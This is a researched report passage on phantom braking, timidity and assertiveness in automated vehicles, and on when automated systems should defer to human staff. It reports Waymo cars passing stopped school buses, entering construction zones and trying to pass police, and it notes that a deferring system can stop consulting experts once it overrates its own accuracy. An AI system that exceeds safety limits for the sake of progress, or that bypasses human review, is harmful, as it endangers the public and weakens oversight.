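The most extensive estimates of the benefit come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the analysis. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) used equipment records for 98 million vehicles and police reports from 16 states. It found that cars with AEB had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

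PARTS's November 2025 follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes*, breaks the result down by injury. The last column below is a rough calculation of how many more crashes the equipped cars would have had without the technology.

| Crashes into the vehicle ahead | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval | Crashes by equipped cars | Crashes prevented |
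|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% | 115,223 | 111,000 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% | 8,375 | 10,400 |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% | 1,064 | 760 |

Some of the "prevented" injury crashes still happened but hurt people less. PARTS suggests that the reduction is smaller for the worst crashes because those crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers. Every car with AEB in the study also had a forward collision warning, so some of the reduction came from drivers who heard the warning and braked.

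Pedestrian AEB has a much smaller effect, reducing injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5% (confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). By the same rough calculation, it prevented about 390 of these crashes, including 140 with serious or fatal injuries. A false alarm for a pedestrian startles the driver behind as much as a false alarm for a car, but pedestrian braking prevents fewer crashes to offset that risk.

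### Does AEB make rear-end strikes more common?

If needless braking causes many rear-end collisions, they should show up in crash statistics even when nobody complains. In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, Cicchino (2017) found signs of this in crashes from 2010 to 2014. Cars with a collision warning and autonomous emergency braking (AEB) that worked at higher speeds rear-ended other vehicles 50% less often but were rear-ended 20% more often. Cars with only low-speed AEB were rear-ended 12% less often.

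The increase may not come only from false alarms, since a car that stops just in time for a real obstacle may also surprise the driver behind. When choosing a threshold, strikes that follow a false alarm belong in the cost of a false alarm, and those that follow necessary braking belong in the cost of correct braking.

Newer cars don't show the same pattern. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) compared crash rates for small SUVs and pickups from model years 2018 to 2023. Those with AEB were struck from behind 6% less often per mile than those without it, with a confidence interval of 1% to 10%. A more cautious method gave an interval from a 14% decrease to a 3% increase, so AEB may have made no difference.

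The mileage figures allow a rough comparison of benefit and harm. Per billion miles, the vehicles without AEB ran into others about 220 times and were hit from behind about 440 times. AEB halved the first number, preventing about 110 crashes. A 3% increase in hits from behind would add 13 crashes. A 20% increase, as in Cicchino's older cars, would add almost 90 and cancel about four-fifths of the reduction.

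Suppose the three million Hondas in the larger investigation each covered 12,000 miles a year and had the same crash rates. Their AEB would prevent about 4,000 crashes a year. Even if all 47 alleged crashes had happened in one year, and another 50 had gone unreported for each one, the total would be about 2,400.

This comparison favours keeping AEB, but it does not justify every false alarm. If better software on the same sensors could prevent as many crashes without the phantom braking, the extra jolts and injuries would have no benefit. One model could also brake falsely far more often than the rest, and the average over nine carmakers would not show it.

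If needless braking leads to more strikes from behind, it also inflates the estimate of AEB's benefit. PARTS's main method assumes that AEB doesn't change how often other vehicles run into a car, and uses those strikes to measure the car's exposure to traffic. Suppose that for every 100 strikes from behind, cars without AEB run into others 100 times and cars with AEB do so 50 times. The method correctly gives a 50% reduction. But if false alarms raised the strikes on cars with AEB from 100 to 120, the method would give a 58% reduction.

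The mileage study was partly a check on this assumption. It found a 50% reduction using miles driven and 48% using strikes from behind, so the bias appears small in the vehicles it covered. It could not adjust for drivers' age or sex, or for road and weather conditions.

### Drivers who switch the system off

False alarms can also lead to deaths indirectly, because a driver who loses patience may turn the system off, and it then prevents no crashes. Suppose a standard setting prevents 50% of a certain kind of crash and a more sensitive one prevents 55%. If the extra false alarms lead a tenth of drivers to turn the system off, the sensitive setting prevents only 49.5% of those crashes overall, slightly fewer than the standard setting.

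In the United States, few drivers seem to turn AEB off. Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts* reports that front crash prevention was on in 94% of vehicles in a 2024 IIHS field check. That is partly because drivers of many newer cars can't disable it, so the figure is weak evidence of whether they trust it. PARTS did not know which cars had the system on when they crashed. If it was off in 6% of them, a measured crash reduction of 49% would imply a reduction of about 52% when the system was on.

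Surveys elsewhere give higher numbers, but they are hard to interpret. CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows* reports that 34% of drivers in Britain and 16% in Australia admitted to switching off AEB. The Australian figure matches a survey by the insurer AAMI, and Paint & Panel's *AAMI Crash Index 2025* gives that survey's figure for lane-keeping systems as 45%. But Suncorp Group's *New AAMI Crash Index research shows one in five drivers disabled their* reports that only one driver in five had switched off any safety feature, so the 45% can't refer to all drivers. If the 16% and 45% are both shares of that one in five, only about 3% of Australian drivers had switched off AEB.

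Drivers' reasons for switching features off are just as uncertain. In the AAMI survey, 13% cited a lack of trust. In a Monash University survey of more than 500 drivers, described in Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch*, the figure was 41%, and nearly half of the drivers who had switched features off said the systems made them anxious or distracted. Neither survey shows how many of these drivers had experienced false braking.

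Drivers can reduce the benefit of lane-keeping systems by switching them off. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* estimates that lane departure systems could address as many as 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles. But PARTS found that cars with lane departure warning and lane-keeping assistance had only 5.3% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road. PARTS thinks the reduction is probably smaller because some drivers switch the feature off. They might do so because, according to University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*, the car may tug at the wheel on winding roads or in roadworks when no correction seems necessary.

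Drivers may also distrust a system but leave it on. A driver who has learned to press the accelerator whenever the car slows for no reason may do the same when there is a real reason to brake. A survey or field check would not count this driver, because the system is still on.

### Rear-end strikes on automated cars

Automated cars have a reputation for being hit from behind. Rear-end collisions made up about two-thirds of the crashes and incidents in Uber's test fleet before the fatal Tempe crash. A high share of rear-end collisions can have a harmless explanation, so this figure may not be strong evidence of needless braking.

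Suppose that, per million miles, a human-driven car is rear-ended three times and has seven other crashes, while an automated car is also rear-ended three times but has only one other crash. Being rear-ended accounts for 30% of the human-driven car's crashes and 75% of the automated car's, although the risk of it is the same for both. The automated car's share is higher because it is better at avoiding other crashes.

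A rate per mile is more informative than a share, but only if both groups drive in similar places and the same kinds of crashes are counted for each. In the mileage study, PARTS cites work by Flannagan and colleagues, who recorded 64.9 crashes per million miles for human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. PARTS's own vehicles had 2.17 police-reported crash involvements per million miles. The ride-hail drivers were probably not 30 times as dangerous, since the studies covered different kinds of driving and counted different crashes. An automated fleet that might look excellent compared with the ride-hail rate would look terrible compared with the PARTS rate.

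Even a fair comparison of rear-end crash rates would not prove that unnecessary braking was the cause. An automated car that keeps to the speed limit or waits for a larger gap in traffic may surprise an impatient driver even if it never brakes for a false alarm. Fault statistics can't show whether braking was the cause either, because police usually blame the driver behind, who may be legally at fault even if the crash would not have happened had the automated car kept going.

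Determining whether braking caused a collision requires records from the car, as in the Zoox case. These can show how hard the car braked, what its software had predicted and whether a vehicle was approaching from behind. Four collisions are too few to give a reliable rate, and NHTSA's summary doesn't include the fleet's mileage or the number of needless stops. An operator with a large fleet could get a better estimate by comparing how often its cars are hit in the seconds after a false alarm with how often they are hit at other times on the same roads. The difference would be close to the added risk of a collision from one false alarm, which is the figure needed for the cost table.

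## Why do some automated cars become too timid to make progress?

A single false alarm usually delays a car by a few seconds, but a car on a busy street makes many decisions in a row, and a false alarm in any of them can stop it. Suppose a turn across traffic requires 50 checks, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the car completes the turn without stopping only 36% of the time. A car can also get stuck when its sensors work perfectly, because its software misjudges what other people will do or because those people learn what the car will do.

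### When every path looks blocked

Robots that move through crowds had this trouble before robotaxis did. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called it the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planning software rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

A simple planner predicts each person's path separately, from their current position and velocity, and its predictions become less certain the further ahead it predicts. For example, a robot half a metre wide might have to pass between two people 1.5 metres apart. The planner keeps the robot two standard deviations away from each person's predicted position, and the standard deviation grows by 0.2 metres with each second of prediction. If the gap is one second away, the two margins take up 0.8 metres, and the robot fits in the remaining 0.7. If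 the gap is two seconds away, the margins take up 1.6 metres, which is more than the gap itself.

Several research groups tried to solve this by predicting each person's movements more accurately, but Trautman (2013) shows in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can still freeze when it knows exactly where everyone is about to walk. People get through crowds by making room for each other, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed ignores this. If two people approach shoulder to shoulder, the robot has to go around them or stop, even though both would happily move over.

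Trautman's planner therefore predicts all the paths together, including the robot's own, and treats combinations in which two paths come too close as unlikely. The predicted paths then bend around each other, leaving the robot a route. The simple planner uses the wrong p in the threshold formula because it estimates the probability of a collision if the robot goes ahead and nobody reacts. If that probability is 10%, but 49 people in 50 would step aside, the actual probability of a collision is only 0.2%.

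Trautman tested the idea over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology at its busiest hours. The best version of the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot that did not expect people to make room for it was so cautious about making room for them that it hit a wall.

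A robot that wrongly expects someone in a cafeteria to step aside may bump into them, but a car that makes the same mistake on a road may kill a pedestrian who is looking at a phone. Carmakers therefore need good evidence of how often people give way before relying on it.

### Planning for the worst case

Designers can also make a car timid by having it prepare for the worst thing other drivers might do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed rules to limit this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that no one can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a motorway can do nothing if the drivers around it decide to hit it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying parked. RSS instead requires that the car never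 cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

They prefer provable rules to crash statistics partly because statistics take so long to collect. They calculate that a company would need about 30 billion miles of driving to show that its car's fatality rate was a thousand times lower than a human driver's, and it would have to start again after every software change.

The best-known RSS rule sets the minimum distance behind another car. It assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, then brakes fairly gently until it stops. The distance is safe if the two cars don't touch:

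d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is its acceleration before it reacts, b is its minimum braking rate afterwards, and B is the front car's maximum braking rate. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The table gives the safe distance for two cars travelling at 30 m/s, about 67 mph.

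| | Milder assumptions | Harsher assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| Acceleration before reacting | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Rear car brakes at | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Front car brakes at | 8 m/s² | 9 m/s² |
| Rear car's travel before braking | 15 m | 32 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 124 m | 182 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 56 m | 50 m |
| Safe distance | 83 m | 163 m |

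At that speed, 83 metres is a gap of 2.8 seconds and 163 metres is a gap of 5.4 seconds. If every car kept the longer distance, a lane could carry about 640 cars an hour, roughly half as many as with the shorter one. If only one car kept the longer distance, other drivers would repeatedly move into the gap, and the car would drop back each time.

Most of the extra distance comes from the assumptions about the car's own response. Starting from the milder set of assumptions, reducing the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² adds 41 metres and doubling its reaction time adds 28, while harder braking by the front car adds only 6. If the rear car could also brake at 8 m/s², 21 metres would be enough. Dependable brakes can therefore do more to make the car less timid than assuming that other drivers will brake less hard.

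Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if designers assume no limit on how hard the front car can brake, the automated car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent normal traffic. They want regulators to set the limits. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and considers this desirable for cars on the road.

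*VLM-CASE* (2026) cites a 2019 argument by Koopman and colleagues that fixed limits are either unsafe or too conservative because braking ability and road friction vary so much. Limits that suit a wet road make a car leave more space than it needs on a dry one, and may still leave too little on ice. Newer methods therefore try to adjust the limits to the conditions.

RSS does not take into account how likely the front car is to brake hard. It allows for any behaviour within set limits, however unlikely, and makes no allowance for behaviour beyond them, even if it is possible. Whoever sets the limits is still judging how likely such behaviour is and how bad each kind of error would be, but those judgements do not appear in the formula.

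### Expecting the worst of a partner

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, October 2026) shows how this rule can affect a planner. The experiment simulated pairs of small one-person vehicles, not cars, that travel side by side so that their passengers can talk. Each vehicle generates possible paths for itself and its partner, scores every combination, and picks one.

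The researchers compared several rules for choosing two vehicles' actions. Their preferred rule chooses the combination of actions that is best for the pair. Under another rule, maximin, each vehicle assumes that its partner will take the worst available action. The researchers tested both rules on four courses with cones as obstacles, running each rule three times in each direction on every course, which gave 24 matched pairs of runs.

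Under maximin, the vehicles' progress score was 0.054 lower than under the preferred rule, which scored 0.87 when they went clockwise. When they went anticlockwise, they stalled five times in 12 runs under maximin, compared with once under the preferred rule. The researchers conclude that assuming the worst makes the two vehicles hesitant.

These results are only suggestive. The loss of progress is about 1.6 times its standard error. Stalls rose by only 0.08 per run over both directions, so clockwise stalls must have fallen. That overall rise has a standard error of 0.16 and could be chance. The experiment also found no clear safety benefit, because contact with the cones varied more between repeats of the same setup than between the rules.

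Another rule failed because each vehicle predicted that its partner would take a contested gap and left the gap free, so both waited. Clockwise stalls rose from 0 to 0.42 per run. Two robotaxis that meet at a narrow point could get stuck the same way if each predicted that the other would go first.

### When people learn that the car will stop

People can also take advantage of a car that always yields. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) describe how pedestrians learn to claim priority every time, leaving the car stuck for as long as they keep coming. They use a model called Sequential Chicken, named after the game in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

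In a simplified, invented version, a car and a pedestrian are due to reach the same spot at the same time. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to slow down or keep going. If only one slows down, the other passes first and the one who slowed loses 2 seconds. If both make the same choice, the conflict remains and they are one turn closer. If it remains after the last turn, they collide, which each considers as bad as losing 1,000 seconds.

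To solve the game, start with the last turn. Let g be the probability that the other player keeps going. Then:

- keeping going costs g × 1,000 seconds on average;
- slowing down costs g × 2 + (1 − g) × 1,000, because they also collide if both slow down.

If both players use the same strategy, the two choices must have the same expected loss, since otherwise both players would pick the one with the smaller loss and collide. That gives g = 50% and an expected loss of about 500 seconds for each player. For the turn before, we replace the 1,000 with this 500 and repeat the calculation, working back to the first turn.

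| Turns left | Chance that each keeps going | Expected loss for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 seconds |
| 5 | 51% | 32 seconds |
| 8 | 56% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 74% | 2.3 seconds |
| 12 | 98% | 2.0 seconds |

Both players usually keep going at a distance and become more likely to give way as they get closer. The game also has one-sided solutions in which the same player always gives way. A car programmed to yield to everyone commits itself to the solution that is best for pedestrians, who never need to slow down.

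Playing the game doesn't help the car against a single pedestrian. It loses 2 seconds by yielding and an average of 2.3 seconds in a ten-turn contest. Playing helps at a busy crossing, where a car that always yields waits for everybody, but a car with an even chance of going first lets only about one person past before it gets through.

The drawback is that the threat of a collision has to be real. The ten-turn game ends in a collision about 0.13% of the time, and a longer approach cannot reduce that below about 0.1%. If each player considered a collision as bad as losing a million seconds, the minimum would be about one in a million. That is still far too high for a car that meets pedestrians all day, and a million seconds is less than 12 days, which is a very low value to put on a life. Soni and Fox suggest that the threat of a vehicle coming uncomfortably close may be enough, because people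 dislike that too.

They tested the model with a real vehicle and 27 people, each of whom crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle carried a passenger who could cut the power. Its top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and the participants had to take small steps so that they were slow too. Every half second during a conflict, the software used the game to choose between full and half speed.

Pedestrians went first in 57% of conflicts. The chance that a pedestrian had already given way rose from about zero at four metres to near certainty close to the vehicle, much as the model predicts. But the best fit implied that participants considered a collision only as bad as a 3-second delay. They knew the vehicle was crawling and someone could stop it, and all three emergency stops involved people deliberately testing that person. The vehicle played the game in every crossing, so the trial doesn't show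 how much time it would save over one that always yields.

### Training for progress before safety

A planner can also learn to be timid. Standing still avoids most penalties for collisions and discomfort, so the training has to reward movement. In Morales and Ferreri's planner, progress is the only reward and everything else is a penalty. They drew a quarter of their training examples from slow driving, because a planner trained only on normal cruising would not learn that standing still has a downside.

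The order of training matters too, according to *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, September 2026). Its planners are built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. In reinforcement learning, such a planner proposes several paths for each scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

When the researchers rewarded the planner for safety and for ending up where a human driver had, it stayed close to its cautious starting behaviour and improved slowly. When they used a reward that gives progress nearly half the weight, it soon drove further but collided more and left the drivable area more often. They solved this by using the progress reward first and then switching to the safety reward, which gives nothing for an unsafe path.

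They applied this schedule to two existing planners and tested them on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. Higher scores are better.

| Planner and training | Progress | Avoiding collisions | Time to collision | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDrive-P³, original | 83.7 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 90.2 |
| AutoDrive-P³, progress first | 88.9 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.8 |
| ReCogDrive, original | 86.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 | 90.6 |
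| ReCogDrive, progress first | 85.9 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 91.0 |
| Human driver | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.8 |

The more timid planner, AutoDrive-P³, gained 5.2 points of progress but became slightly less safe. ReCogDrive lost a little progress and became safer. Both planners' overall scores rose, and the training took 40–50% less time.

Whether AutoDrive-P³ improved depends on how much worse a collision is than a delay. In the benchmark, a collision can lose the whole score for a scene, while making no progress loses five-twelfths of it. The benchmark therefore treats a collision as only 2.4 times as bad as not moving. By a rough calculation, the planner gained about 17 points of progress for each point it lost on collisions. That's a good trade at the benchmark's ratio, but a poor one if a collision is hundreds of times as bad as a delay.

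### Timid and unsafe at the same time

A timid car can still be unsafe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports that Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, passed only six of 14 simulated tests of basic driving skills.

The automated driving system was mostly too cautious in the tests it passed. It overreacted to 81% of vehicles that cut in ahead of it, and in 71% of cases it waited several seconds after someone had cleared a crosswalk. Yet when people crossed outside a crosswalk, it had a collision in 79% of cases. In simulated city traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

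Moving the system's action thresholds would reduce one fault but worsen the other, so reducing both requires better detection, prediction and planning. The researchers note that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result is weak evidence about robotaxis now in service.

### How Waymo's cars became more assertive

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has been trying to make its cars less timid for more than a decade. In 2015, when Waymo was still a Google project, its leader, Chris Urmson, called the cars "a little more cautious than they need to be". *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you* (Groden, 2015) reports that they braked for even minor threats and came to a complete stop at every stop sign. Human drivers had rear-ended them in 12 of their 16 minor accidents. As with Uber's test fleet, that share doesn't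 prove that needless braking caused the collisions.

Google's engineers were already teaching the cars to creep forward at junctions, which shows other drivers what a car is about to do. Creeping is a safer way to claim a turn than the threat in Sequential Chicken, because the car can still stop.

By late 2025, people in San Francisco were noticing a bigger change. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in such a busy city and that overly passive cars become disruptive. He also said that traffic rules can conflict. A car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck must either block the road or cross a double yellow line, and Waymo's cars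 now cross the line as a human driver would.

People had complained about the old style. One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown and had once waited several minutes in one behind a double-parked car. She now finds them as good as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass alarmingly close to other vehicles.

Others preferred the old caution. A pedestrian said a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he was past the front of it. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn, and Bindley describes another that changed lanes without signalling. Residents also reported cars rolling through stop signs, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely.

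Only some of this behaviour reflects a trade-off between safety and progress. Passing a parked truck saves minutes and adds a small risk that the designers can weigh. Failing to signal saves no time, so it is more likely to be an error.

Passengers elsewhere also disagree about caution. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China, all aged 19 to 29. Overly cautious driving was one of their most noticeable frustrations, but some felt safer than with a human driver because the cars were cautious and obeyed the law.

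### Did less caution cost safety?

Waymo's crash record has not obviously become worse. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that the differences were larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

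These totals mix driving from before and after the change of style, but we can roughly separate the two periods using two sets of figures for crashes that set off an airbag. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the totals up to June 2025. Waymo estimates that by June 2026 its cars had been in 357 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives the figures for the year in between.

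| Period | Miles driven | Waymo's airbag crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2025 | 96 million | 34 | 159 | 79% |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 175 million | about 44 | about 276 | about 84% |

Waymo's rate of airbag crashes fell from about 0.35 to 0.25 per million miles while residents were describing its cars as more aggressive. This is evidence against a large increase in such crashes from more assertive driving. It doesn't show that assertive driving is safer, because Waymo was also improving its software and changing where it drove, and it hasn't published the date when the driving style changed. The rate might have fallen further if the style had stayed the same.

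Crashes with serious or fatal injuries are too rare to show whether assertive driving makes them more likely. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles, a 95% reduction, which implies that its cars had only about three. Even if assertive driving had doubled the risk, the increase would be hard to tell from chance.

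An independent study by IIHS also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The reduction was smallest in San Francisco, the city that Ludwick gave as the reason for more assertive driving. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) puts it at 35% there, compared with 71% in Los Angeles and 76% in Phoenix. The study didn't compare Waymo's earlier driving with its later driving, so it cannot show whether the change of style affected the crash rate.

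Waymo's cars have also made an error that suggests too little caution. In December 2025, the company recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped to let children on or off. The law requires drivers to wait for the bus whether or not a child is visible, so passing one is a miss even if nobody is hurt. A car that is quicker to go around stopped vehicles might make this mistake more often, but so might one that fails to recognise the bus's signals. No public evidence links the recall to the change in driving style.

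The other failure happened on freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones and one tried to pass police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

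A planner that has learned to be assertive in going around delivery trucks might wrongly try to pass a line of slow police cars, because the two situations look a little alike. This explanation is speculative. The software may instead have failed to recognise the police cars or the edge of the work zone, and a more timid car with the same fault could have made the same mistakes.

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out most of this behaviour. It covers crashes that cause any injury, cause serious injury or set off an airbag, and an earlier version of Waymo's page limits it to surface streets. A car can pass a school bus, drive into a work zone or frighten a pedestrian without adding to these totals. The totals also leave out harm from too much caution, such as the delays when Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco's streets during a blackout in December 2025.

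## When should a system stop and ask a person?

Some of the cars that stalled in San Francisco's blackout had no obstacle ahead and were waiting for a person to answer a request. When a driverless car's software is uncertain what to do, it can send a request to remote assistance staff, who give advice but don't drive the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can accept or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

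Asking a person takes too long in an emergency. The car approaching the faint shape at dusk has about 1.9 seconds before it must brake. A message between a Waymo car and staff typically takes 0.15 seconds each way if the staff are in the United States and 0.25 seconds if they are abroad. That leaves a person about a second and a half to understand the scene and reply, so the car has to brake first and ask afterwards.

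### When is a question worth its cost?

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), by Chow, describes the best rule for when a recognition system should reject a doubtful case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should reject whenever the probability of the first class is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system decides by itself when that probability is below 20% or above 80%, and asks a person when it is in between.

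Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes as the limits move. Suppose that lowering the highest chance of error a system accepts from 21% to 20% sends another 1% of all cases to a person. About a fifth of those cases would have been errors, so the error rate falls by about 0.2 percentage points. An operator can use this to estimate how many errors each extra reviewer would prevent, if the system's probabilities are calibrated.

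A car's two errors have different costs. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm and d the cost of asking. Correct decisions cost nothing, and for now the person is always right. The expected costs are:

- driving on: p × M
- taking the protective action: (1 − p) × F
- asking: d

The car should ask when p is between d/M and 1 − d/F. Below d/M, driving on has a lower expected loss than asking, and above 1 − d/F, the protective action does.

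This interval exists only if d is below MF/(M + F). That limit is the expected cost at the two-option threshold, where driving on and taking the protective action are equally bad. An answer is most valuable at that threshold, so asking is never worthwhile if it costs more than the limit. With the running example's costs on an empty road, the limit is just under 2 units. Unnecessary braking does so little harm on an empty road that it would rarely be worth taking up a person's time.

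The limit is higher once the car has stopped. Suppose it is in front of the shape and can drive over it, turn back or ask. Driving over a real hazard still costs 990 units, and turning back for a plastic bag costs 40 because the passenger loses several minutes. If asking costs 4 units, the car should ask when p is between 0.4% and 90%. Asking is worthwhile at some probabilities as long as it costs less than about 38 units.

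People also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from remote staff. All seven companies had assured the office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

If the person in the invented example wrongly clears 5% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of harmless shapes, the interval for asking shrinks to between 0.6% and 39%. Most of the narrowing is at the upper end. A car that is fairly sure of a hazard has little to gain from asking, because a mistaken "go ahead" would be very harmful.

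The car's probability estimates may also be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off, and proposes a separate rejection threshold for each class. This method had advantages in classifying images from several remote sensors. For a car, it would mean tuning the two ends of the interval separately on recorded cases.

### When many cars ask at once

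So far we have treated d as fixed, but most of it comes from the car waiting in the road, and the length of that wait depends on how many other cars need a person's help at the same time.

Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If requests rise to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 30 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 15 minutes. Suppose also that each question costs 1 unit for staff time plus 3 units for every minute the car blocks a lane. The next table shows when the stopped car should ask.

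| Wait for an answer | Cost of asking | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 | 0.4% and 90% |
| 5 minutes | 16 | 1.6% and 60% |
| 10 minutes | 31 | 3.1% and 22.5% |
| 15 minutes | 46 | Never |

These figures include only the car's own delay. Suppose the surge lasts 30 minutes and requests then fall to 20 a minute, so the queue takes another 30 minutes to clear. One extra request at the start of the surge gets a prompt answer, but it makes the queue one car longer for the next hour. This adds a total of 60 minutes to the other cars' waits, which costs 180 units. Adding the original 4 units brings the cost of the question to 184, far above the limit of 38.

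A threshold chosen for a single car therefore doesn't suit the whole fleet. The operator could instead raise d in every car's software until requests fall to 40 a minute. Staff would then spend their time on the questions where an answer saves the most.

Ordinary doubts rarely cause such a surge, because they arise independently in each car. If each of 3,000 cars asks once every 100 minutes on average, staff receive about 30 requests a minute. The number exceeds 40 in about 3% of minutes and reaches 60 in about one minute in a million. But if a blackout makes 800 of the cars ask once every 21 minutes, requests rise to about 60 a minute and stay there. Years of ordinary service could suggest that 40 answers a minute is ample, but they provide almost no evidence about a day when a single cause makes many cars doubtful at once.

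### Learning to defer

In machine learning, "learning to defer" means training a system to learn when to decide a case itself and when to pass it to a person. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most research on the problem considers one model and one person, with the rule learned in advance from labelled cases. Some newer methods account for human limits. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a person's accuracy changes as work accumulates, and keeps the workload between a minimum and a maximum.

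In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model an AI system that answers questions and gives a confidence level for each answer. A policy either accepts the answer or sends the question to human experts, who may already have a queue. The researchers prove that the best policy defers to the experts when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the expert's time plus the cost of the future congestion that one more question will cause. The threshold therefore depends on the length of the queue.

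The researchers compared their method with one that ignored the queue, using 50,000 queries from a set of medical exam questions. When experts answered each question before the next arrived, allowing for the queue made no difference. When the experts were slower, costs stayed low only if the method allowed for the queue.

A system that learns from experts finds out whether its own answer was right only when it asks one. If it overestimates its accuracy early on, it may stop asking and never correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore start with a deliberately low estimate, so the system asks more often until it has enough evidence. This extra caution shrinks as the experts' answers come in.

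The model assumes that experts are always right and that each question is drawn independently from the same mix of easy and hard ones. A queue can still form by chance or because the experts are slow, but the model doesn't cover a blackout that suddenly makes questions both more common and more alike.

### The San Francisco blackout

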